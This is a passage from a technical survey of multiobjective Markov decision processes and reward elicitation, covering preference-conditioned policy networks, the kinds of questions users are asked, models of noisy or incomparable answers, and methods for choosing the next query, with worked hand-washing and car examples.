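*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives examples in which, even with only two objectives, the number of Pareto-optimal value vectors from deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Some of those policies may be dominated, and an approximate set can be much smaller. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that if a problem is easy to solve for known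 weights, as an MDP is, and the number of objectives is fixed, a set of polynomial size can come close to the best value for every weight vector.

### One neural network for all weights

Much recent work trains a single neural network instead of storing a list of policies. The network takes the state s and the user's weights w as inputs and outputs a policy π(a | s, w), so changing w changes the behavior immediately. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses such a network to steer simulated humanoid robots. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that store many policies, for which the main difficulty remains covering all trade-offs with reasonable resources.

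Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways these networks go wrong. One comes from applying the weights too early in each training step. If an action does better than expected on one objective and worse on another, the weighted sum of these differences can be close to zero, and the network learns little from the action. Their method, D³PO, computes a separate update for each objective, limits the size of each update, and only then applies the weights. Without the limits, applying the weights first or last would give the same result.

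The other failure is collapse, in which the network ignores the weights and behaves the same way for everyone. D³PO counters this by penalizing the network when the difference in its behavior under two nearby weight vectors is out of proportion to the distance between them. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed this penalty, the network for a simulated humanoid collapsed to a single trade-off.

They compared D³PO with five other methods, giving each the same amount of experience. On the humanoid task with two objectives, D³PO's average value over sampled weights was about 50% higher than the best competitor's. On a building-control task with nine objectives, three methods that train a set of policies had not finished after five days, and D³PO's average value was only about 2% higher than that of the best other method that finished. GPI-LS, a later method by Alegre and colleagues that combines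 optimistic linear support with generalized policy improvement, did not complete any of the tasks within five days.

Nine objectives in a continuous domain are well beyond what πWitness could handle, but the network solves a different problem. πWitness finds every nondominated policy, and the region vertex algorithm bounds the error for every possible user. Ambadkar and colleagues report averages over sampled weights and the overall spread of the trade-offs found, but neither limits the loss of the worst-served user, as a regret guarantee must. Their method also still maximizes a weighted sum, so it is no better than the earlier methods for a user who needs P4 in every run.

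The penalty against collapse is also an imperfect fit for weighted sums, because it requires the network to change its behavior steadily with w. In a finite MDP, the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly, as at w = 2/7 and w = 5/8 in the hand-washing example, so the network cannot reproduce it exactly. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the jumps by replacing the weighted sum with a smooth nonlinear utility. They prove that, for finite MDPs and under mild conditions on the preferences, each preference then has exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector, which changes only slightly when the preference changes slightly.

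## What users are asked and how they answer

A system with a good set of stored policies still has to find out which one suits its user. It asks questions, and each answer removes part of the feasible reward set ℛ. Questions that look equally useful in theory can differ greatly in practice, because people can directly judge which of two weeks of hand-washing went better, but not the reward for a single moment, which exists only in the model.

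### Bounds and standard gambles

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier mainly ask users yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", which they call bound queries. Delage and Mannor had asked for the reward itself. A yes or no is easier to give than a number, but the user still needs some idea of how good a reward of b is.

Decision analysts get around this with a standard gamble. The user chooses between an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one with probability 1 − p. Taking the certain outcome implies

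r(certain) ≥ p · r(better) + (1 − p) · r(worse)

In the earlier example of a person stalled at one step of a task, a moment with the step done is worth 1, a moment stalled without a prompt is worth 0, and a moment stalled with a prompt is worth −c. The system could ask a caregiver to choose between a moment stalled without a prompt and a coin flip between the other two. If she chooses the moment without a prompt, then 0 ≥ ½ · 1 − ½ · c. She doesn't have to estimate c, because her choice already shows that it is at least 1 and that the best policy is always to wait.

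She has to judge each moment purely for itself, which is difficult. If "the step is done" makes her think of the rest of the wash going well, the coin flip will look better than it should, and the system will underestimate c. This is the same confusion between reward and long-term value as before, and rephrasing a bound as a gamble does not prevent it.

Gambles also rely on people treating probabilities as expected-utility theory requires. The thesis *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* shows that the standard elicitation process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's risky choices better, and develops a process that is compatible with it. Under that theory, people underweight large probabilities. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for gains, people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. If an outcome is worth 0.8 to someone,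 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, they should prefer a 90% chance of the best outcome to getting the 0.8 outcome for certain. But if they treat the 90% as 71%, they will choose the certain outcome. The system then records its value as at least 0.9 and permanently removes the true reward from ℛ.

In Regan and Boutilier's problem of dividing computing resources between servers, the users are the servers. Each server can compute how useful an allocation would be to it, but only by running a lengthy optimization and simulation. The bound query suits respondents like these, for which answering is slow but not confusing.

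### Local and global questions

A reward that is a sum of terms, one for each feature of the state, allows smaller questions. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides*, illustrates this with cars. Each feature gets a local value between 0 and 1, and a scaling factor says how much that feature matters:

| Feature | Scaling factor | Local value of this car |
|---|---|---|
| Color: red | 0.2 | 1.0 |
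| Doors: two | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Power: 280 hp | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The car is worth 0.2 · 1.0 + 0.3 · 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.85.

A local question varies one feature and keeps the others fixed. For example, the system might ask whether a buyer would prefer 280 horsepower for certain or a gamble between the best engine (350) and the worst (150). A buyer with the values above is indifferent when the chance of the best engine is 0.7. The system cannot learn from local questions whether power matters more than color, so it must also ask global questions, which compare complete outcomes. It might ask the buyer to choose between a car with the best engine and the worst of everything else, and a gamble between the best car in every respect and the worst. The buyer is indifferent when the chance of the best car is 0.5, and this probability is the scaling factor for power.

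Planning relies on linear constraints, but the scaling factors and the local values multiply each other. We keep the constraints linear by treating each product as a single unknown uᵢ. For example, if a user chooses the 280-horsepower engine over a gamble that gives 350 horsepower with probability p and 150 otherwise, then u(280) ≥ p · u(350) + (1 − p) · u(150). Every answer gives a linear inequality in these unknowns, so ℛ remains a polytope.

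Regan and Boutilier brought this structure to MDPs in 2011. They developed ways to elicit additive rewards and to plan while the rewards are still imprecise, and tested them on autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves, like the servers above) and assistive technology. The structure helps these two kinds of domain in different ways. The 2009 version of the server problem has 900 state-action pairs. But a server's usefulness depends only on its own allocation (four levels) and its own demand (three levels), so two servers have only 24 unknown numbers between them, and local questions can supply much of the needed information. A hand-washing domain whose states are described by yes-or-no facts also has few unknown numbers, but there a local question can only establish which of a fact's two values is better. Global questions, which are the harder kind, are needed to establish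 how much one fact matters compared with another.

An additive form exists only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same probabilities. For example, a coin flip between "finished and unprompted" and "unfinished and prompted" gives a one-half chance of finishing and a one-half chance of a prompt. So does a coin flip between "finished and prompted" and "unfinished and unprompted". A daughter who places extra value on her father finishing *by himself* will prefer the first coin flip, so no sum of separate terms fits her preferences. Generalized additive models allow for this because one term can cover several features at once. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* proposes a way to elicit such models with local questions alone. Boutilier (2012) also emphasizes local questions but states that global ones are required to calibrate them.

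### Comparing runs, policies and event counts

All the questions so far are about single moments, so they can lead to the soapy-hands mistake described earlier. Suppose finishing the wash is worth 1, and a caregiver says soapy hands are worth 0.5, although they are worth nothing in themselves. With a discount factor of 0.8, lathering forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, while rinsing at once is worth 0.5 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.3, so the system keeps the person lathering. If the system had asked the caregiver to choose between lathering forever and rinsing, she would easily have chosen rinsing.

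Questions about complete courses of events avoid the confusion because they are directly about long-term value. The user weighs everything that happens, and the system infers which rewards are consistent with the user's judgment. The three versions of these questions appear below the questions about single moments. G stands for the totals collected in one run, V for a policy's expected totals, and f for its occupancy frequencies.

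| Question | Constraint from an answer | Keeps reward apart from long-term value? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reward at least b? (or a gamble) | r(s, a) ≥ b or r(s, a) ≤ b | No | Requires judging a moment in isolation |
| How do these features compare? | A linear inequality in the terms uᵢ | No | Fails if features interact |
| Which of these two runs is better? | w · G ≥ w · G′ | Yes, if the runs are complete | Irrelevant detail, and nothing about how often each run occurs |
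| Which of these two policies is better? | r · f ≥ r · f′ | Yes | Hard to take in |
| Which of these two sets of event counts is better? | w · V ≥ w · V′ | Yes | Leaves out anything not counted |

It matters whether users see complete runs. If a clip of handwashing stops while the hands are still soapy, a user may give it credit for the rinse they expect to follow, and the system will attribute that credit to the soap.

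Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* shows that a robot that asks its operator to pick the best of k options can do as well by offering only policies as by offering any other kind of option. But a policy is a long table of states and actions, and few people could tell from one how safe a car following it would be.

Regan and Boutilier suggest in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation* that counts of the relevant events may be easier to grasp, and that a system could generate the counts it expects from each policy. If we read the points in the hand-washing example as counts of steps, the system could ask, "Would you rather have ten steps completed and two managed alone, or seven of each?" This question compares P1 (prompt at once) with P2 (wait, then prompt), and the answer shows whether w is above or below 5/8. The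 counts are enough for a user who cares only about averages of the listed events, but they don't show whether the person was upset, so a daughter who cares about that for her father may answer by guessing.

### Showing a policy as a few weighted runs

Shao and colleagues look for something between a single run and a whole policy. Single runs mislead, they argue, if one policy produces either a good run or a bad one at random while another always produces a mediocre one. No single pair of runs can show which policy the user prefers. (Each answer is still a valid constraint on the weights. It just isn't a verdict on the policies.)

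They propose a weighted trajectory set, a short list of complete runs with a probability attached to each. A traveler going to the airport might see that a certain road takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, when there has been an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The policy must be able to produce every run in the list, and the weighted average of the runs' totals must equal the policy's value vector. With k objectives, k + 1 runs are always enough.

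The reason is Carathéodory's theorem: any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. Take k + 2 runs with totals G₁, G₂ and so on. There are always numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that

Σᵢ cᵢGᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢ = 0

because this is a system of k + 1 equations with k + 2 unknowns. Subtracting t · cᵢ from the weight of each run changes neither the average nor the sum of the weights. Increase t from zero until some run's weight reaches zero, drop that run, and repeat until k + 1 are left.

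A policy can produce an astronomical number of runs, however. With 128 states and 10 steps there could be 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, so the system cannot list them all and then compress the list. Shao and colleagues instead build the runs one step at a time:

1. For every state and every number of remaining steps, compute the expected totals from there to the end.
2. List the states that could follow the starting state. Score each of these one-step beginnings by what it has collected so far plus what the policy can expect from there on. The weighted average of the scores is the policy's value vector.
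3. Compress the list to at most k + 1 beginnings.
4. Extend each remaining beginning by every state that could come next, which leaves the average unchanged, and compress again. Repeat until the runs are complete.

With three objectives and 128 states, the list contains at most 4 × 128 = 512 beginnings. For |S| states and H steps, the running time grows as k⁴H|S| + kH|S|², which is polynomial.

Showing the user a random sample of runs would be simpler. With a number of runs proportional to (log k)/ε², the sample averages are all within ε of the true ones with high probability. But Shao and colleagues point out that a sample can easily miss rare events. Suppose one car crashes once in 1,000 drives and another once in 10,000. If the system shows 100 drives of each, there is about a 90% chance that the user sees no crashes. A user who cares only about safety would then see no difference between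 the cars, even though one crashes ten times as often.

A weighted set does include the crashes if crashes are one of the objectives. The method preserves only the average of each objective. Suppose a journey takes 40 minutes with probability 60%, 50 minutes with probability 30% and three hours with probability 10%, for an average of 57 minutes. If time is the only objective, two runs are enough, and the method may return 50 minutes at 95% and three hours at 5%, or 40 minutes at 88% and three hours at 12%. Both pairs average about 57 minutes, but the first shows the traveler half the real risk of a three-hour journey, and the second overstates that risk by a fifth. If the number of accidents is also an objective, the method preserves the 10% probability.

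This distortion is harmless if users care only about averages, as Shao and colleagues assume. But a traveler with a flight to catch may well choose a subway trip that takes 60 minutes over a road trip that averages 54, because going by road carries a one-in-ten chance of missing her plane. No positive weight on saving time can explain that answer. The display showed her the risk, but the model cannot account for her response to it.

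### Noise and near-ties

People cannot always tell which option they prefer. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" in response to a bound query as evidence that the reward is within some small ε of b. Shao and colleagues do the same for policies. Their user names a favorite only if the two values differ by more than ε, and otherwise calls the policies indistinguishable, which means that

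|w · (V − V′)| ≤ ε

An answer that two options are about equal can tell us more about w than a clear preference. P1 is worth 2 + 8w and P2 is worth 7. If ε is 0.2 and the user cannot tell them apart, then 8w − 5 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so w is between 0.6 and 0.65. A clear preference for P2 would have shown only that w is between 0 and 0.6.

The system can estimate ε by asking the user to compare a policy with a diluted version of it that does nothing with probability η. If the policy is worth 7 and the user first notices the dilution at η = 0.05, then ε is about 0.05 · 7 = 0.35. Two users with the same priorities rank policies the same way, but the one with the longer weight vector notices finer differences.

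This user never makes mistakes, only declines to answer. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of people who do make mistakes, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the user's utility. Someone with w = 0.5 values P2 at 7 and P1 at 6, so they choose P2 about 73% of the time and P1 about 27%. If they happen to choose P1, a system that treats answers as strict constraints concludes that w is at least 5/8 and loses the true weight permanently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same answer makes w = 0.8 about three times as plausible as before relative to w = 0.5, and later answers can reverse the shift.

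If answers are treated as noisy and none ever rules out a reward, ℛ never shrinks, so the worst case over ℛ never improves. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers as an open problem for minimax regret. The model also assumes that mistakes are random and most frequent when the options are close. A caregiver who confuses reward with long-term value makes the same mistake every time, so the system gives more weight to the wrong answer each time it asks her again.

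### Incomparable options

A choice can also be hard because one option is much better in one way and much worse in another. Drago and colleagues let people answer that the first of two runs is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. In practice, most systems discard the pairs that people cannot rank. Drago and colleagues distinguish pairs that people cannot rank because the question is unclear or the information incomplete from pairs they cannot rank because the objectives conflict. Their model covers only conflict, where an answer of "incomparable" is informative because it shows where the objectives conflict.

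In their framework, each run has a utility for each of d objectives, and δ is the list of differences between the two runs. They require a model of the answers to behave sensibly at the extremes:

- If the first run is far better on every objective, "first" must be the most probable answer, and likewise for "second".
- If the runs are equal on every objective, "equivalent" must be the most probable.
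- If each run is far better on some objective, "incomparable" must be the most probable.

Fitting such a model to data means minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answers people gave. If the loss is convex, any local minimum is also a global minimum, so a simple downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse solution. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the utility difference. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the requirements has a loss that is convex in δ for all four answers.

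Let d = 2 and consider only pure conflicts, δ = (x, −x), where x ranges over the real numbers. Suppose all four losses are convex.

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most probable of four answers, so its probability is at least 1/4 and its loss is at most log 4. A convex function that stays below a ceiling along an entire line must be constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
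2. At x = 0, "equivalent" must be more probable than "incomparable". Both probabilities cannot exceed 1/2, so p is less than 1/2.
3. Toward both ends, "equivalent" must become less probable than p. Its loss is then higher at both ends than in the middle, and a convex function with that shape rises without limit. The probability of "equivalent" falls to zero.
4. Far out, "first" and "second" must therefore share the remaining 1 − p. Neither can exceed p, so each keeps a probability of at least 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses stay below a ceiling at both ends too, so their probabilities are also constant.
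5. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. But "equivalent" was supposed to be likely in the middle and to vanish at the ends, which is a contradiction.

The model that Drago and colleagues propose has to live with this. It gives each answer a score and makes the probability of the answer proportional to the exponential of its score:

- first: ½ Σᵢ δᵢ
- second: −½ Σᵢ δᵢ
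- equivalent: α
- incomparable: κ · √d · std(δ) + β

Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives disagree. The parameters α and β describe how readily the person calls options equivalent or incomparable, and κ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. The model meets the requirements if α > 0 ≥ β and κ is above a threshold that is 0 for two objectives, about 0.31 for three, and higher for more.

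If a single run under P1 collects (10, 2), a single run under P2 collects (7, 7), and these totals are the utilities, then δ is (3, −5). With α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 0.5, the person calls the runs incomparable about 78% of the time, prefers P2 about 13% of the time and gives one of the other answers about 9% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, with equal weights of 0.5, allowed only a choice between the runs and gave P2 a 73% chance, which hides that this person usually finds the runs incomparable.

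Without convexity, a search can end at a poor fit. Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a fitted model, but the lack of convexity adds a term that does not shrink to zero. The designer must also know how many objectives there are, and finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a given set of comparisons is NP-hard.

### When the objectives themselves are unknown

Most of the methods covered so far assume that the system can already measure each objective and only the user's weights are missing. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) instead specify the weights and learn the objectives. A teacher sees two short segments of behavior together with a weight vector w and says which segment is better under those weights. A neural network r̂ then learns one reward per objective by fitting a Bradley–Terry model in which a segment's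 utility is the discounted sum of w · r̂(s, a).

Because the system sets the weights, it knows them, and it can separate the objectives when the weights vary from question to question. If a user instead answers according to their own unknown weights, the comparisons determine at most the combined reward w · r. Doubling every score on one objective and halving its weight would not change any answer, so the system could not tell what the objectives were.

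"Which of these drives is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%?" is hard for a teacher to answer, because applying numerical weights is scarcely easier than stating them. Questions that put all the weight on one objective, such as "Which drive is safer?", are much more natural. Mu and colleagues prove that with a perfect teacher these single-objective questions are enough to find every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that no weighted sum would select. They define a perfect teacher as one who can compare any two segments under any weights, never contradicts an earlier answer and always has transitive preferences.

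In the experiments, a "scripted teacher" answered in place of people, calculating each answer from the task's true reward. On standard benchmarks, the method performed about as well as the same learning algorithm with direct access to the true reward, and it did better on simulated energy storage and highway driving. The teacher's answers contain no information that the true reward lacks, so the method probably did better because the learned reward is easier to optimize.

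### How people answer

The same caution applies to much of this literature. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation*, a program answers the questions using a randomly drawn true reward. Shao and colleagues prove their guarantees for a user who follows their model exactly. The claims in these works that bound queries are less demanding than exact rewards, and that weighted runs are easier to interpret than policies, are plausible guesses about people.

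Chen, Boggess and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, did ask people. They recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them a grid map on which a robot had to reach a destination. The robot had three objectives: a short route, little risk, and as many packages as possible collected on the way. Each participant expressed their priorities in four ways:

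- typing in the weights
- rating the importance of each objective on a scale
- comparing the names of the objectives in pairs
- comparing pairs of routes, each of which was the best for one objective

Chen and colleagues turned each of the four sets of answers into a weight vector, then merged the vectors into a range for each weight. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement between methods. Because the weights must sum to 1, the range for one weight can further limit the others. In an example with two objectives, one weight is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the other is between 0.5 and 0.9, so the first can be at most 0.5.

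The participants then saw two plans on each of three maps, one that fitted their stated preferences and an arbitrary one that did not. They chose the plan based on their preferences 63% of the time (71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps), and they rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. The result is statistically better than chance, but the margin is small given that the other plan ignored their preferences. The elicited weights may have been poor, or three weights may not capture how people judge a route, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show which of the four methods produced the best weights, because it merged them before planning.

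Participants also compared a single route with a plan that left some choices open. They found the open plan more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but did not like it significantly better overall. People may therefore welcome a menu of acceptable actions, like those Song and Marrero build for blood pressure treatment, even if they don't clearly prefer it to a single action.

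Chen and colleagues state that different methods can yield different weights for the same person and that preferences can change over time. They do not report how much the weights from their four methods differed, and they did not measure such change. Both would matter when choosing a method. If two methods give weights of 0.5 and 0.7 on completion in the hand-washing example, the first leads to P2 and the second to P1, and more questions of either kind would only narrow the estimate around the weight that method gives. Changing preferences cause a different problem for systems that keep every constraint. If a daughter prefers P2 to P1 in January, the system limits w to at most 5/8. If her father's health declines and her true weight rises to 0.8 by June, the January constraint still excludes it, however carefully she answers later.

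## Choosing which question to ask next

In the hand-washing example, two questions are enough to find any user's best policy. The system first asks the user to compare P1 (prompt at once) with P2 (wait, then prompt). If the user prefers P1, their weight on completion, w, is above 5/8, and the system can stop. Otherwise, it asks the user to compare P2 with P3 (never prompt), which shows whether w is above or below 2/7. The system then has the right policy, although it has only narrowed w to an interval that covers more than a quarter of the scale.

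Measuring w directly, by halving its range with each question, could take much longer. For a user with w = 0.3, the system would ask whether w is at least 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375 and so on, and would need six questions to be sure that P2 is best. Most of that effort would go into locating w precisely, even though its exact value makes no difference.

A system can skip more questions in larger domains. Many entries in a reward table belong to states that no good policy visits, and many others could change a great deal without changing which policy is best. A system that can recognize these entries doesn't have to ask about them.

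### Gaps and frequencies

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation* introduces two simple rules for choosing bound queries, which ask "Is r(s, a) at least b?". Both start from the gap between the highest and lowest reward that a pair of state and action could still have:

Δ(s, a) = max over r in ℛ of r(s, a) − min over r in ℛ of r(s, a)

- Halve the largest gap: ask about the pair with the largest Δ(s, a).
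- Current solution: ask about the pair with the largest value of max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} · Δ(s, a).

Here f gives the occupancy frequencies of the system's current minimax-regret policy, and g gives those of the imaginary adversary's opposing policy. Both rules set b at the midpoint of the gap, so either answer halves it. The current-solution rule gives no weight to a state-action pair that neither policy reaches, however uncertain its reward is.

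The weighting is a rule of thumb, and it can pick the worse question. Regret depends on r · g − r · f, so a reward cancels out if both policies collect it equally often. In the earlier example of a person stalled at one step, suppose the cost c of a prompt is between 0 and 2, and a moment with the step done is worth between 0.5 and 1.5. The minimax-regret policy then mixes "always prompt" and "always wait" equally, with a maximum regret of about 0.94. Both policies spend most of their time in the state "done", so the current-solution rule selects that state's reward as the one to ask about, and the answer lowers the maximum regret to 0.75. Asking about c, which has the larger gap, would have lowered it to 0.47.

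*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* tests the current-solution rule on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The rule reduced maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. Fewer than 50 queries were enough to find a near-optimal policy, and the remaining queries served to prove how good it was.

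The current-solution rule ended with reward intervals at 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% for halving the largest gap. Yet regret fell faster under the current-solution rule, which used no questions on most pairs and up to eight on a few that mattered.

The same experiments paired both rules with maximin policies, which maximize the worst-case value. Except at the very start, the system that used minimax regret and the current-solution rule achieved a better worst-case value than the maximin systems, because it asked more useful questions.

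The second test was the two-server computing problem. Regret was almost zero after 200 queries. These concerned on average 106.5 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12%, compared with 68% when the same rule used maximin policies. The rule found the important pairs without using the structure of the rewards, but 106.5 is still far more than the 24 unknown numbers that the rewards depend on. A system given this structure could have asked about those numbers directly. Eight bound queries about each, 192 in total, would narrow every number to 1/256 of its original range.

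Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tested both rules again on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states. Over ten rounds, bound queries reduced worst-case regret efficiently. But the loss to the simulated user fell faster when the system used the same rules to pick a state and the user named the best action there. This advice did little to reduce worst-case regret, and it requires a user who knows the best action. Choosing states for advice by either rule worked badly in another set of problems, where many routes led to the same goal. Benavent and Zanuttini attribute this to the rules' difficulty in finding useful advice away from the system's current planned route.

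### The value of an answer

A Bayesian system has a probability distribution over w, perhaps based on earlier users, and can calculate in advance how much it expects to gain from a question. Two measures are common:

- Expected value of information: Σₓ Pr(x) · (value of the best policy after answer x) − (value of the best policy now)
- Expected information gain: H(w) − Σₓ Pr(x) · H(w given answer x)

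H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Without asking anything, the system would choose P2, which is worth 7. If it asks users to compare P1 and P2, three in eight will prefer P1, which is worth 8.5 to them on average, and the rest will prefer P2. The question is therefore worth 3/8 · 1.5, or about 0.56 points.

The two measures give different results once the system knows that w is above 5/8. Asking whether w is above 13/16 would still yield one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. But P1 is best for everyone in that range, so the value of the question is zero.

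Information gain is nevertheless popular, although recent results show that much of it can be irrelevant to the decision. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) generates pairs of routes with high information gain and tests them on 10 simulated users. Compared with the best competing method, it reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in a grid world and 97% on street maps, but the accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points. Accuracy on the street maps had little room to improve because it was about 90% before the first question.

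One remedy is to choose questions for what they reveal about the decision instead of the reward. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of treatment outcomes. The method picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the proportion of patients of a given type for whom treatment gives the preferred outcome. That proportion alone determines the best policy, so the system doesn't need to learn the rest of the clinicians' preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead identifies the features of a robot's task that preferences still need to settle, and focuses its questions on pairs of movements that differ on those features.

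Other work makes these calculations feasible for larger models. Computing information gain requires many samples of the rewards a user might have, which are hard to draw when the reward is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to draw them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) chooses which pairs of responses people should compare. Its parameter α controls whether the system picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain (α = 0) or compares strong candidates with each other (α = 1).

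### Looking more than one question ahead

Both measures consider one question at a time, which can lead a system to stop too early. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user values two neighboring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05. The system doesn't know which of the six neighboring pairs the user likes. Each pair has a decision that produces one of its two outcomes at random, and a seventh decision produces a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

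Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible. Choosing the decision for one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if the other is, an average of 0.725, so the safe outcome is still better. If the user dislikes the outcome, four pairs remain and the average is lower. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has an expected value of zero and the system asks nothing. Yet a sequence of two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the value from 0.75 to 0.95. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, asking them would subtract only about 0.05 on average if the answers were reliable.

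Boutilier therefore treats the interview itself as a sequential decision problem, specifically a partially observable MDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are the questions, each with a cost, and the final decisions, which end the process. The answers are noisy observations of the hidden state. If B is the system's current distribution over utility functions and Bₓ is the distribution after answer x, the best achievable value is

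V(B) = max{ best expected value of deciding now, max over q of (γ · Σₓ Pr(x) · V(Bₓ) − cost of q) }

The formula also determines when to stop, which is when no question is useful enough to justify asking. The system does most of the computation before it interacts with the user, and can then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second.

However, V has no convenient formula because both the possible utility functions and the possible questions form a continuum. Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions. On a problem with only four outcomes, the main part of the computation took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The approximation was so loose that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

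*Preference Construction* (2025) also treats questioning as an MDP, but plans only from the current point in the interview. After each answer, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. It rewards reducing uncertainty about the user rather than improving the final decision, so it can look further ahead and still ask about details that are irrelevant to that decision.

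*Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plans when to question the user. The system learns what each option delivers by trying it out, with separate limits on trials and questions. If it asks too early, it may show the user poor estimates of the options, but if it waits too long, it will have used trials on options the user would never choose. Planning the timing by simulation found the best option more often than asking at fixed intervals. Each question compares the two options that currently look best, since the order of the others makes no difference.

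### Asking only when planning is stuck

The methods so far choose a question and then plan again. Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* instead asks questions during planning. Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly improves the values by choosing the best action in each state. The interactive version does the same without knowing the rewards, and asks the user only when it cannot determine which action is better.

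At the start, the system knows the order of the possible rewards, r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ, but not their sizes. For each action it counts how many of each reward the action can be expected to bring, discounted as usual. To compare two actions, it tries three steps in turn:

1. Check whether one action brings at least as many rewards of every level or better. If so, it wins whatever the sizes are.
2. Solve a linear program to check whether earlier answers already imply that one of them wins.
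3. Ask the user.

With three reward levels worth 0, x and 1, the system might need to compare one top and one bottom reward with two middle ones. Neither option wins at the first step. If earlier answers have shown that x is at most 0.4, the second step picks the first option, because its total is 1 and the other's is at most 2 · 0.4 = 0.8. If earlier answers don't decide the comparison, the system asks the user which option is better. The number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

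That is still more than necessary, because the original algorithm asks a question as soon as it cannot rank two actions. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes. First, the system waits until it has computed every action's counts, because if the third of three actions beats both of the others, there is no need to ask which of those two is better. Second, it asks the remaining questions in order of usefulness. The best-performing usefulness score draws 5,000 rewards from ℛ and favors the question that divides them most evenly. (Work on one-shot choices follows a similar principle. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) lists "choice balance" among its criteria for a good question, meaning that the possible answers should be about equally likely.) Third, the system tolerates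 small errors in early rounds, when the values are rough anyway, and gradually reduces the tolerance to zero.

The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, with each change added to the previous ones. COACH is the full version of the hand-washing system.

| Domain | Original | Waiting | Ordering | Tolerating early errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 189 | 109 | 87 | 66 |
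| COACH | 170 | 115 | 78 | 71 |

On random MDPs, the number of questions grew slowly with the number of states and much faster with the number of distinct rewards. A weakness is that the questions use expected, discounted counts, so a user may have to compare 0.7 good moments and 1.2 poor ones with another fractional mixture. Early in the process, these mixtures also describe only the next few steps.

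Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, combine questions and planning in decision trees, where choices alternate with chance events and each path ends in an outcome such as a profit. The algorithm does not know how much the user values each outcome. It works backward from the last decisions. At each decision, it removes the options that cannot be best under any utility function consistent with the user's answers, then asks questions until the maximum regret among the remaining options is at most δ/η, where η is the largest number of decisions on any path. It then keeps one option and moves to earlier decisions, so the losses along a path add up to at most δ.

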